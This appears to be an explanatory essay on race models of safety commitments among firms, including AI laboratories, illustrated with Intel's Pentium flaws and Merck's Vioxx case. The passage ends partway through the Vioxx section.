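# How firms have behaved when close to a decisive technological lead

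## What a decisive lead is, and what race theory predicts

In some industries the firm that pulls ahead in a new technology stays ahead for years and collects most of the profit. Firms close to that position have often made public promises about safety or quality, such as testing products before selling them, selling products that work correctly, or keeping customers' data private. Some firms kept these promises and others dropped them. Examples come from microprocessors, painkillers, vaccines, airliners, social networks and driverless cars, and the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now in a similar position. Economists and political scientists study these contests with race models, which make fairly definite predictions about when firms will keep their promises.

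A decisive lead is an advantage large enough that rivals are unlikely to catch up and most of the market, or most of the power, goes to the leader. The size of the lead matters less than lead time, which is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's present position. A six-month lead means very little for a product that customers replace every year, but filing a patent six months before a rival can bring two decades of exclusive sales.

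Leads tend to become decisive in winner-take-most markets, where the first or largest firm ends up with most of the profit. Patents can produce such a market, because a rival that invents the same thing a week later may be barred from selling it. Scale can too, since a firm with ten times the sales spreads its design and factory costs over ten times the units. Switching costs discourage customers from leaving if they would have to retrain staff or rebuild systems. Network effects make a product more useful to each user as others join. A patent rewards the firm that invents first, even if it then spends years on testing, whereas network effects build only after release and so reward the firm that ships early, even with an unfinished product.

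For AI, *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists switching costs and two feedback loops. In one, users' prompts and corrections improve the model, which draws in more users. In the other, a laboratory with a better internal model can use it to build the next one faster. These may not add up to a decisive lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work) would not obviously gain such a lead over the losers. But a firm acts on the prize it expects, so a mistaken belief in a decisive lead can change its conduct as much as a correct one.

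A firm in a race is the leader if it is clearly ahead, a follower if it is clearly behind, and neck and neck with a rival if neither is clearly ahead. A safety commitment is a stated promise to test a product, wait before releasing it, disclose information about it or hold it back, in order to protect safety or, where they are at risk, correctness or privacy. An outside check is a regulator, court, large customer or other body outside the firm that can stop or delay a release.

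### The decision to keep or break a promise

Suppose a promise costs time, and breaking it would improve a firm's chance of winning. The firm gains by breaking it when

(gain in the chance of winning) × (prize) > (chance of detection) × (loss if detected).

Suppose a prize is worth 100 and skipping a round of tests raises a firm's chance of winning it by 5 percentage points. Skipping the tests is then worth 5 to the firm, but if it is caught, it loses 20 through fines, lawsuits and lost customers. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected loss is 2, so the firm comes out 3 ahead by breaking its promise to run them. If an outside check raises the chance of detection to 50%, the expected loss is 10 and the firm does better to keep its promise. The break-even point is a 25% chance of detection.

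The 5-point gain from a shortcut depends on the firm's position in the race. A leader with a 95% chance of winning can gain at most 5 points from any shortcut and will probably gain about one, so even the weak 10% check is enough to deter it. For a firm neck and neck with a rival near the finish, the same shortcut might raise its chance of winning by 15 points. That gain is worth 15, and only a chance of detection above 75% would outweigh it. The prize can also grow. If it becomes clear that the market will tip to one firm and the prize is 300, even the original 5 points are worth 15. Being close to victory while the outcome is still open therefore raises the gain from a shortcut, on the left side of the inequality, while an outside check raises the expected penalty on the right.

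A check before release is stronger than the formula suggests. A regulator that must approve a product before sale can remove the gain from skipping tests, because a firm that skips them cannot sell the product. Courts usually act after release, sometimes years later, and a firm may give less weight to a penalty that far off.

### Future profits as a reason to keep one's word

Firms sometimes keep quality up without any outside check, and Klein and Leffler (1981) modeled when they do so in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. In their model, buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, no court enforces promises, and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. A firm can sell poor goods at the price of good ones for one period, after which every buyer learns of it and none will pay that firm the higher price again. The firm stays honest only if the future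 profits it would lose are worth more than the one-time gain.

At an interest rate *r*, honest profits of *H* a year are worth *H*/*r* today, and a single year of cheating that earns *C* is worth *C*/(1 + *r*). Honesty is more profitable when *C*/*H* is below (1 + *r*)/*r*, which is 21 at 5% interest. But at the perfectly competitive price *H* is zero, so the firm always cheats. Buyers therefore have to pay a premium above cost to give the seller something to lose. Firms in a close price war have thin margins and so little to lose by cheating, which is a separate reason to worry about them.

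The condition also depends on how quickly buyers discover cheating. Suppose an honest firm earns 10 a year, worth 200 today at a 5% discount rate, while a cheating firm earns 30 a year until buyers find out and nothing afterwards. Cheating is worth about 29 today if buyers find out after one year, 194 after eight years and 213 after nine, so it pays more than honesty only if it stays hidden for at least nine years. A longer delay of harm, meaning the time between a product's release and the point when damage can be seen and traced to it, can therefore make cheating more profitable than honesty with no change in anyone's character. Klein and Leffler assume that buyers communicate instantly, and note that slower communication raises the premium needed to keep firms honest. They add that if buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales, so each firm bears only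 part of the cost of its own cheating.

On this account, a leader in a winner-take-most market should be the most careful firm as long as its customers can leave, because it earns the largest stream of future profits. Switching costs and network effects, which often make a lead decisive, also weaken customers' threat to leave. Suppose that threat accounted for 15 of the 20 units of loss in the earlier example. Once the rivals are gone, the loss is 5, and the expected loss is only 2.5 even with a 50% chance of detection.

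### The two-team race

The best-known model of safety in a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's product works with probability *s*; otherwise it causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its product works, 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's product works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. The number *e*, called enmity, is how much less a team gets when a rival succeeds instead of it. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

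Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by dropping to a safety level just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way gives the follower about *s* − *d*. Staying behind gives it (1 − *e*)*s*, the value of the leader's success discounted for enmity. The follower stays behind as long as

*s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

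The leader's payoff is its own safety level, *s*, so it chooses the highest level that won't lead a rival to overtake it. The winner's safety therefore equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead | Winner's safety, enmity 0.8 | Winner's safety, enmity 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

With enmity at 0.8, disaster occurs 87.5% of the time when the lead is 0.1 and half the time when it is 0.4. At the smaller lead, the leader's safety level is 0.125, and the follower would have to drop its own to 0.025 to win. That would give the follower a payoff of 0.025, the same as it gets by letting the leader win (0.2 × 0.125), so it has no reason to cut its safety that far. If the leader were slightly safer, the follower would gain by cutting its own safety enough to win the race.

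In a winner-take-most market enmity is high almost by definition, because the runner-up gets so little. The formula fits commercial cases less well in another respect, because it assumes shared harm, which falls on rivals and everyone else as well as on the firm at fault. With private harm, which falls mainly on the firm and its customers, a follower would receive its payoff for losing, 1 − *e*, even if the leader's product failed. It would then stay back as long as *s* − *d* is no more than 1 − *e*, so at enmity 0.8 and a lead of 0.1 the leader could choose a safety level of 0.3 instead of 0.125. Close races should still be worse than lopsided ones, but the difference should be smaller for a painkiller that harms its users than for a technology that endangers everybody.

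Armstrong and colleagues also found that giving teams more information can raise the chance of disaster. With two teams at maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the chance is zero if neither team knows even its own capability, because both choose full safety. It is 33% if each team knows only its own capability. If both teams know both capabilities, it is 42%, because teams that discover they are close cut their precautions.

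### How much a small lead is worth

Research involves luck, so the weakest assumption in that model is that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a number called decisiveness, *m*. A team ahead in performance by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*mk*)). If *k* is 0.2, the team ahead wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 98% of the time when *m* is 20.

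Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because both sides give up safety for a little extra speed only when that speed does much to determine who wins. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the value given by the earlier formula, and the follower's safety approaches the leader's multiplied by (1 − *e*). In that limit, a follower with enmity 0.8 takes only a fifth of the leader's precautions.

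Whether openness makes a race safer also depends on how decisive the race is. In a worked case with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities made the race safer than secrecy when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above. Teams ease off when they learn they are far apart and race harder when they learn they are close. The second reaction outweighs the first only in a highly decisive race.

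A firm's conduct also depends on whether it believes it is ahead or behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the 1950s, when the United States was ahead but spent years racing as if it were far behind, because it believed Soviet boasts and its own secret estimates. When Washington learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

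*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over many periods, and its result partly contradicts the two-team formula. A follower with little capability, or with only moderate enmity, does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. A capable follower that badly wants to win cuts corners while it is still behind, and the shared risk then falls once it draws level. In this model, the most dangerous moment may come just before the race is neck and neck. Choosing between the two models requires evidence from real cases, but that evidence may not be clear, because a firm slightly behind and a firm exactly level are hard to tell apart from outside.

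### The number of firms

Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually add danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, each one races even though the expected value of reaching AGI has become negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the same trap as a "suicide region", and adds that well-designed legal liability can deter unsafe release even when the worst outcome is extinction. The trap arises only when a catastrophe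 would also harm firms that stay out of the race. A drug company that stays out of a market, for example, does not suffer when a rival's pill turns out to be dangerous.

An earlier model by Polborn (2025) predicts the opposite effect. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further entrants make every firm less reckless. Each entrant lowers every firm's chance of winning the prize without reducing the danger they share, which would explain the different result. The effect of adding firms seems to depend on modelling choices that nobody has settled empirically, so a prediction about the number of competitors would be weaker than one about the gap between them.

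*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) attributes most of the extra risk in a modeled AI race to the desire to win. In its scenario, three racing laboratories go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power goes to research would stretch that to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. The contest for the prize accounts for roughly 65% of the gap in risk, averaged over two methods of calculation, and the rest comes from each laboratory ignoring the danger it imposes on the others. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs borrowed from a scenario, so the split between causes is more informative than the totals. If the starting risk is 25%, the contest's share falls to 44%.

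Both of these 2026 models also cover how one firm's promise affects its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to go slower makes competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partially, and one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every laboratory.

Competition can also make firms wait. In the two-period model of Choi and colleagues, a firm can either release early, which shows the market whether its product is safe, or hold back and run its own imperfect tests. If rival products share the same design, one firm's release also shows whether the others' products are safe. Each firm may then prefer to let another go first, and at moderate levels of risk too few release early, even when the industry would gain from the information. At lower levels of risk, the advantage of being first outweighs the benefit of waiting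 and firms release too soon, while at high levels no firm releases early.

### Why firms that would stop together do not

At Davos in January 2026, the heads of the AI companies Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why this kind of agreement does not lead firms to stop. In their model, two firms advance a technology, and each can quit permanently at any time. Progress by either firm raises the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the danger disappears only when both have quit. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to quit if and only if the other does.

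If each sees at once when the other quits, they do stop. A firm that quits knows that its rival will notice and, with nobody left to beat, will quit as well. Delay breaks this logic. A firm that quits first stands still while its rival, unaware, keeps taking its customers and keeps the danger alive. Each would rather go second. In the simplest version, perpetual racing can sustain itself whenever the rate at which news of a stop arrives is below

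*ra*/(*h* − *a* + *b*),

where *r* is the discount rate, *a* the growth in profit from a firm's own progress, *b* the damage from a rival's progress and *h* the rate at which disaster strikes. With *r* at 0.1, *a* at 0.5, *b* at 0.25 and *h* at 1, that works out at one fifteenth: the race can run on forever if news takes more than fifteen periods on average to arrive. More dangerous technologies need less monitoring, since a higher *h* makes racing worth less.

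The outcome also depends on trust if each firm suspects that the other might be a type that never quits. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling trust, stopping together and racing forever are both possible. At high trust, two sensible firms will probably stop. Faster monitoring shortens the wait for a rival to respond, but it also means a firm loses less by racing until the rival has visibly quit. In one worked example, with the odds of a sensible rival at about 1 in 12, cutting the average delay below 2.3 periods rules out a simultaneous stop. A firm gains by quitting first only if the delay is below about 0.6 periods.

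*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), drops the strong assumption that firms quit for good. Firms can pause and resume, while knowledge of how to make the technology safe advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the leading product is ahead of that knowledge. In the "pacing equilibrium", the follower always races, while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe and then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. Of the two patterns, only racing can be sustained when the danger is low, and only pacing when it is high. In between, either can be. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while has more to gain from breaking the pause.

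Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that information adds risk appears contradictory because teams can use information differently depending on whether the race is repeated. In a single-shot race, learning that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to cut more corners. If the race continues, firms can see when a rival holds back and do the same.

### Four predictions

These models support four predictions that the record of real firms can confirm or contradict.

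1. Safety falls when rivals are neck and neck. Broken promises should cluster in periods when the lead is short or changing hands, and more so where a small edge settles the outcome.

2. Followers gamble. This applies to followers close enough to win and with a great deal to lose by coming second. Hopeless ones should drop out, and some will wait if a rival's release would test their own product for them.

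3. A large lead is spent partly on safety. A comfortable leader should test longer and pause more readily than a pressed one, though it will not slow down enough to lose its place. A secure leader that rushed anyway would count against this.

4. Promises that served to win customers lapse once rivals are gone. If buyers cannot leave, the threat that kept the firm honest is gone too, unless an outside check replaces it.

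The last two can apply to the same firm at the same time. A firm with a secure lead can easily keep a promise that takes time, such as running a longer trial, because no rival is close enough to overtake it. But a promise that reduces revenue, such as not exploiting customers' data, still reduces it just as much after the rivals have gone, and breaking it becomes less risky.

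## Intel: the Pentium division flaw of 1994 and the gigahertz race of 2000

Intel sold faulty processors in 1994 and again in 2000. In 1994 it had no close rival in chips for personal computers. By 2000 it was nearly level with Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a much smaller company, in a contest to sell the fastest processor. Both times, the commitment at risk was that a processor should run software correctly and calculate accurately. No lives were at stake, and the harm was private, falling on customers and Intel itself.

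### The division flaw

Intel processors ran about 80% of the world's personal computers in 1994, according to Time's *When the Chips Are Down*. The newest, the Pentium, had gone on sale the year before. Gwennap, in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, a December 1994 analysis for the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report, wrote that corporate buyers saw "few viable alternatives" to it. (The FPU, or floating-point unit, is the part of a chip that does arithmetic with fractions.)

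The Pentium divided about twice as fast as its predecessor, the 486, because it worked out two binary digits of the answer at each step instead of one. At each step it looked up a value between −2 and 2 in a table of 2,048 cells, using the leading digits of the divisor and of the remainder so far. Later steps can make up for a slightly wrong value, but not for a 0 where the table should hold a 2, and five cells had that error. Intel blamed a script that had dropped five entries. *Intel's $475 million error*, an analysis of the chip under a microscope, found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that points to a mathematical mistake about where the edge of the table should lie.

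In the best-known example of the flaw, a Pentium divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Multiplying the answer by 3,145,727 should return 4,195,835, but the flawed chip returned 4,195,579, 256 too low. With randomly chosen numbers, an error occurred about once in 9 billion divisions.

There is little evidence that a rush to market caused the flaw. Robert Colwell, an architect of Intel's next processor, later wrote that managers had pressed engineers to shrink the circuit shortly before release. *Intel's $475 million error* rejects this story because the circuit's lookup table had unused rows that anyone trying to save space would have removed, and because the older design that the engineers had supposedly adapted had no such table.

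### Seven months from discovery to recall

Intel's own testers found the error in May or June 1994. The company corrected the design but did not tell the public, and it went on selling the flawed version. By December 1994 it had shipped an estimated 4 to 5 million flawed Pentiums. The corrected chips were slow to arrive, and Gwennap, writing in March 1995, thought Intel had been waiting to combine the fix with other changes in the next full revision of the chip.

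Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, exposed the problem. He describes how in *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011), which is named after the chip's division instruction. He was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, when he noticed on 4 October that his Pentium's totals disagreed with those of an older machine. He spent more than two weeks ruling out his programming tools and the circuit board, and he reproduced the error on a display model in an office supply store. He called Intel on 24 October. After six days without an answer, he emailed about a dozen journalists and software authors, one of whom passed the message to a colleague who posted it online.

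On 2 November an Intel manager told Nicely that the company already knew about the flaw and offered him two corrected chips. The trade press reported the story on 7 November, and CNN followed two weeks later. Intel said it would replace chips only for customers who needed the accuracy. Callers had to describe their work to Intel's staff and leave a $400 deposit against the return of the old chip. According to Gwennap, Intel would eventually replace the chip of anyone who insisted, but its staff tried to talk ordinary users out of asking for a replacement.

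On 12 December, IBM, a large buyer of Pentiums, stopped shipping computers that contained them. Eight days later Intel offered every owner a free replacement, no questions asked. The Los Angeles Times article *Intel, in Shift, to Offer Free Replacement of Flawed Chip* reports that chief executive Andrew Grove apologized for a policy that had seemed "arrogant and uncaring". Intel's *1994 Annual Report* records a $475 million charge for replacing and writing off the chips, equal to about 13% of what the company spent that year on research, factories and equipment.

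### Was the flaw negligible?

Intel based its case on an estimate that an average spreadsheet user would meet an error about once in 27,000 years, assuming 1,000 divisions a day on random numbers and one error in every 9 billion divisions.

IBM (1994) disputed both inputs. Numbers in real calculations are not random. On a computer, for instance, 4.1 minus 1.1 is very slightly different from 3, and divisors just under 3 can trigger the flaw. IBM estimated that one divisor in 1,000 was dangerous and that one numerator in 100,000 would then produce an error, or one wrong answer in 100 million divisions. It also assumed 15 minutes of continuous calculation a day, or 4.2 million divisions. Together these figures imply an error every 24 days.

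IBM's figure was too high for ordinary users. Gwennap pointed out that a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions when it recalculates. A given division on a Pentium either always goes wrong or never does, so repeating it adds no new risk of error. More than 80% of errors also fell beyond the sixth digit. IBM had a commercial motive too, since it was about to sell computers with a competing processor, the PowerPC.

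Independent estimates of how often the flaw caused errors varied widely with the kind of work. Tests by the magazine PC Week, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds Both IBM, Intel Off on Error Rate* (1994), found that people who often divided large numbers could meet an error every 44 days. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt put the rate anywhere from one in 40 billion divisions to one in a few thousand, depending on the program, according to Stanford News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*. Gwennap calculated that an engineer running 100 million divisions a day would get a wrong result about every three months.

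Intel was probably right that most owners would never notice. Nicely, who seems to be the only person who found the flaw during real work, largely agreed with its analysis. The argument was much weaker for engineers and scientists, whom Intel was trying to win over with the Pentium's faster arithmetic. Unlike a failing memory chip, which usually crashes the computer, this flaw produced a wrong number without warning. Even a correct estimate of average risk did not justify keeping quiet, because people doing sensitive work could have switched machines or checked their results if they had known. An editorial in Microprocessor Report made that point in February 1995, and added that Intel should not have sorted customers by need when they had all paid for the same product.

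Sales of Pentium computers kept setting records through December, according to Intel's annual report, so lost sales did not force the reversal. But Intel had to protect its name, which it was spending $150 million to promote in the "Intel Inside" advertising campaign, and which was under threat from tens of thousands of angry callers, the press and IBM. This is close to Klein and Leffler's account, in which a firm keeps its word to protect future profits, except that Intel's buyers had no alternative and took months to put pressure on the company.

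### Disclosure as a promise

In early 1995 Intel published a list of the Pentium's known flaws, the first time it had done so for any of its main processors. Computer makers and large software firms had previously seen such lists only under confidentiality agreements. Intel planned to update the list monthly and publish new entries about 30 days after telling manufacturers. Gwennap counted 42 flaws for one version of the Pentium and 21 for another, most of them invisible to users. Only one other processor maker, MIPS Technologies, offered anything similar.

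The new policy did not cover the older 486, tens of millions of which were still in use, and Intel declined to rate the flaws by seriousness. The replacement guarantee covered only the division error, not the other flaws on the list. Still, the two policies together put pressure on rivals to match them or look secretive.

Intel also made later flaws cheaper to repair. Engineers could not change the Pentium's built-in instructions after manufacture, but its successor, the Pentium Pro, could load small corrections each time the computer started. Intel had added this feature for its own testing and saw its wider value after 1994. When another flaw surfaced in 1997, Intel acknowledged it and offered a software fix instead of new chips (Los Angeles Times, *Intel Confirms Flaw in Latest Chips*, 1997).

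The promise Intel made after the Pentium flaw was easy to keep while business was good, but it became harder once Intel had a serious competitor.

### The race to one gigahertz

AMD's Athlon processor, released in August 1999, took the performance lead from Intel. Diefendorff (2000), in *Athlon Wins Race to 1GHz by Hair*, blamed Intel for underestimating AMD and for indecision and internal conflict that delayed its next design. Intel therefore had to keep raising the clock speed of its existing design, the Pentium III. Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes each second, and 1 gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. Buyers treated clock speed as the main measure of quality.

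In December 1999 Intel announced an 800-megahertz (0.8 GHz) chip before it had many to sell. *Most Significant Bits* (1999), a news column in Microprocessor Report, called the announcement "more smokescreen than a strong response". Intel had planned to start shipping a 1 GHz chip in the second half of 2000, according to the trade paper TWICE. By early March 2000 it had committed to the end of June, Computerworld reported. AMD (2000) announced its own 1 GHz chip on 6 March, and Intel brought its launch forward again, to 8 March.

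Diefendorff thought neither Intel nor AMD would have launched a 1 GHz chip so soon without the other. Both reached that speed mainly by raising the voltage on chips they already made. Very few customers needed it, since most software ran well at 0.6 GHz. The companies were competing for prestige at the top of the range, where neither made much money. Intel was level with AMD on speed but still supplied the processors for about 80% of personal computers, so it was never close to losing the market.

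During this race Intel kept its new promise at least once. Intel (2000) announced on 10 May that a component on some of its circuit boards could make computers restart or freeze, and in extreme conditions might corrupt data. It had produced the corruption only in laboratory stress tests, but it offered replacement boards anyway. The recall covered about a million boards and cost $200 million (Richtmyer, 2000, *Intel conducts chip recall*).

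### The 1.13 GHz recall

On 31 July 2000 Intel launched a 1.13 GHz Pentium III, which it described as the "world's highest performance microprocessor for PCs". AMD was expected to release a 1.1 GHz chip within weeks.

The same day, in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Next Paper Release*, Thomas Pabst reported that his sample kept crashing but ran perfectly when he slowed it to 0.85 GHz. A missing software update turned out not to be the cause. The review site AnandTech had a sample that passed all its usual tests, so Pabst might have had a bad chip. Kyle Bennett, who ran another review site, HardOCP, then tested three samples in front of an Intel engineer. All three failed to compile the Linux kernel, which means translating the core of the operating system from source code into a program the computer can run. Other processors finished this routine job without trouble.

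Intel first said that the chips failed only when they ran above their temperature limit of 62°C. Pabst reports in *Latest Update On Intel's 1.13 GHz Pentium III* that Bennett measured 37°C. On 28 August, hours after AMD said it was shipping its 1.1 GHz Athlon, Intel halted shipments and recalled the chips it had sold.

The fault arose because the chip's rated speed was almost as high as the speed at which it started to fail. Manufacturers normally leave a wider gap. Signals inside a processor must pass through its circuits and settle before the next tick of the clock, which comes after 1 nanosecond at 1 GHz and 0.88 nanoseconds at 1.13 GHz. Raising the voltage makes transistors switch faster, but it also produces heat, which slows them down.

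The first chips of this design ran at 1.65 volts, and Intel raised that to 1.70 for the 1 GHz version. For the 1.13 GHz version it used 1.75 volts according to AnandTech, or 1.8 according to Pabst, and fitted a larger cooler with two fans. Pabst found that the special circuit board Intel approved for the chip ran noticeably slower than a comparable board, and suspected that Intel had slowed it to hide the instability. He concluded that Intel was selling an overclocked chip, one running faster than its design could reliably support. Independently of Pabst, Krewell (2000), in *Intel Recalls 1.13GHz Pentium III*, judged that the design had reached its speed limit on Intel's manufacturing process at the time.

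*Latest Intel recall hurts its image* (Volpe) quotes chief executive Craig Barrett as saying Intel had "overlooked a few obscure applications". That description is hard to accept, because one of the two programs that failed was SYSmark 2000, the test Intel had used to advertise the chip's speed in its launch announcement. The announcement gave a score of 208, against 197 for the 1 GHz version.

Barrett also denied that Intel had been trying to get the chip out before its competitor. An Intel spokesman, Howard High, told Computerworld that the company felt pressure to get every product out. He also said that the two review sites had told Intel about the failures a few days before the launch, which went ahead anyway. The evidence that the race was to blame is circumstantial but fairly strong. This was Intel's third launch in eight months with few chips to sell, and its new Pentium 4, starting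 at 1.4 GHz, was only a few months away. By waiting, Intel would mainly have lost a short spell as the maker of the fastest chip.

### Lead size, outside detection and speed of correction

| | 1994 | 2000 (1.13 GHz chip) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel's position | Far ahead | Neck and neck on speed, far ahead on sales |
| How Intel learned of the fault | Its own tests, May or June | Reviewers, late July |
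| First outside report to full recall | About eight weeks | About a month |
| Faulty chips shipped | 4 to 5 million by December | Probably under 20,000 |
| Cost to Intel | $475 million | Negligible |

In 1994, with a large lead, Intel broke the part of its commitment that cost money. It had no need to hurry, but it kept the flaw secret and rationed replacements, as one would expect of a firm whose customers could not easily leave. In 2000 it gave up testing time and safety margin, which fits the prediction that firms take less care when rivals are neck and neck. But AMD was in the same race, and AnandTech thought AMD's 1.1 GHz chip was entirely capable of that speed. Intel cut corners because its design had reached its speed limit and AMD's had not. Intel may therefore have been a follower in the summer of 2000, slightly behind and trying to hide it. Its behavior would then fit the model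 in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where a firm cuts corners while catching up, as well as it fits the simpler model of a two-team race.

Outsiders exposed both faults after release, using only a computer. The Pentium engineer Ken Shoemaker thought the 1994 outcry grew so large because any owner could type in the famous division and see the wrong answer. Intel could argue that the error was rare but could not deny that it existed. In 2000 reviewers could easily see a crash, but one sample was not enough to settle the matter, and Intel did little to help. Pabst says Intel left him out of a Pentium 4 briefing that other sites received, which he took as retaliation.

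Intel corrected the fault faster in 2000 partly because so few chips were involved. One analyst, Ashok Kumar, put the number below 10,000, while Pabst estimated 10,000 to 20,000 computers. Dell had taken orders but not shipped any. Intel could recall a batch that small without hurting its results, so the 1.13 GHz episode is weak evidence that the company had learned from 1994. The circuit-board recall in May is better evidence, because Intel announced a fault affecting about a million products while the race was under way.

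## Merck and the painkiller Vioxx, 1996-2004

Merck, an American drug company, sold the arthritis painkiller Vioxx from May 1999 to September 2004. The drug caused heart attacks, which are so common among older people that neither patients nor doctors could tell which ones it had caused. This made the harm much harder to see than the Pentium flaw, which any owner of an affected chip could reproduce with one division. Merck had trial evidence of the danger for the last four and a half years that it sold Vioxx.

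People with arthritis had long relied on drugs such as ibuprofen and naproxen, which can cause ulcers and sometimes fatal bleeding. These drugs block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, while COX-2 drives much of the pain and swelling, so a drug that blocked only COX-2 promised relief without the bleeding. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved two such drugs, Celebrex, from G.D. Searle and Pfizer, in December 1998, and Vioxx in May 1999.

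Vioxx reached $2 billion in sales faster than any earlier Merck drug, according to *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005), a memo that Democratic congressman Henry Waxman based on 20,000 pages of company documents. In April 2001 Vioxx had 51.2% of the market for the new class of painkillers, so Merck was nearly level with its rival and had no decisive lead.

Merck had made only a general commitment and had not promised to run any particular test, unlike the vaccine makers who pledged in 2020 to wait for trial results. Heinley (2006), writing on the company's behalf in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, said that Merck had always been committed to scientific integrity and patient safety, and that its marketing gave balanced and accurate information about risks.

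### Suspicions before the launch

COX-2 also helps blood vessels make prostacyclin, which prevents clots, while COX-1 helps blood cells make thromboxane, which promotes them. A drug that blocked only COX-2 might therefore make clots more likely, and clots cause heart attacks and most strokes. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) describes a study that Merck sponsored in 1996-97, in which Vioxx cut traces of prostacyclin in healthy volunteers' urine by about half. The academic researchers had written that the drug reduced the body's production of prostacyclin, but at Merck's request they changed this to say that COX-2 "may play a role" in producing it.

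Krumholz and colleagues gained access to Merck's papers by taking part in lawsuits against the company at the plaintiffs' request. The lawsuits produced some 20 million pages, according to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*. The few messages that became famous are ones that Merck's opponents found useful, so they are not a fair sample of what the company's staff thought.

In 1996 Merck officials wrote of a "substantial chance" of significantly more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx, according to Berman, in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*. They were worried about how to design a trial comparing Vioxx with an older painkiller. Many older people take aspirin to prevent clots, but aspirin also irritates the stomach, so allowing it in the trial might hide Vioxx's main advantage, while banning it would leave the Vioxx group unprotected against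 clots. In February 1997 a Merck executive, Briggs Morrison, wrote that a ban would lead to more clots and "kill the drug". Alise Reicin, a Merck scientist, suggested leaving out patients with heart disease, so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident".

A trial without aspirin had to exclude those patients, because doctors could hardly take aspirin away from people who needed it. But the reason Reicin gave was that excluding them might keep a difference from showing.

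### The VIGOR trial

Merck began the Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research trial (VIGOR) in January 1999, hoping to prove that Vioxx was easier on the stomach and to persuade the FDA to remove a stomach warning from the label. The trial randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx, at twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, or to naproxen. Half the patients stayed in the trial for nine months or more. Patients could not take aspirin, and the trial excluded people who had had a heart attack or stroke.

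Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems compared with naproxen, but patients taking it had about five times as many heart attacks (20 versus 4). With about 2,700 patient-years in each group, that is 7.4 heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year on Vioxx and 1.5 on naproxen.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial in November 2000 with three of the Vioxx heart attacks missing. The article gave percentages of heart attacks instead of counts. It presented the result as a lower risk on naproxen (a relative risk of 0.2), although it reported every stomach result as Vioxx compared with naproxen. Five years later, the journal's editors published the numbers below in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005).

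| Heart attacks in VIGOR | Vioxx | Naproxen | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All patients, without the missing three | 17 | 4 | 4.25 |
| All patients, complete | 20 | 4 | 5.00 |
| Patients with a medical need for aspirin | 8 | 0 | – |
| Everyone else, without the missing three | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Everyone else, complete | 12 | 4 | 3.00 |

The three omissions changed the overall ratio only a little, but they all came from the group with no medical need for aspirin, so they made Vioxx seem dangerous only to people already at high risk. Even the complete count for the lower-risk group is too small to rule out chance. Still, the high-risk patients accounted for only about 4% of the time patients spent on Vioxx but 40% of the heart attacks, a serious warning for a drug that Merck was selling to older people in general.

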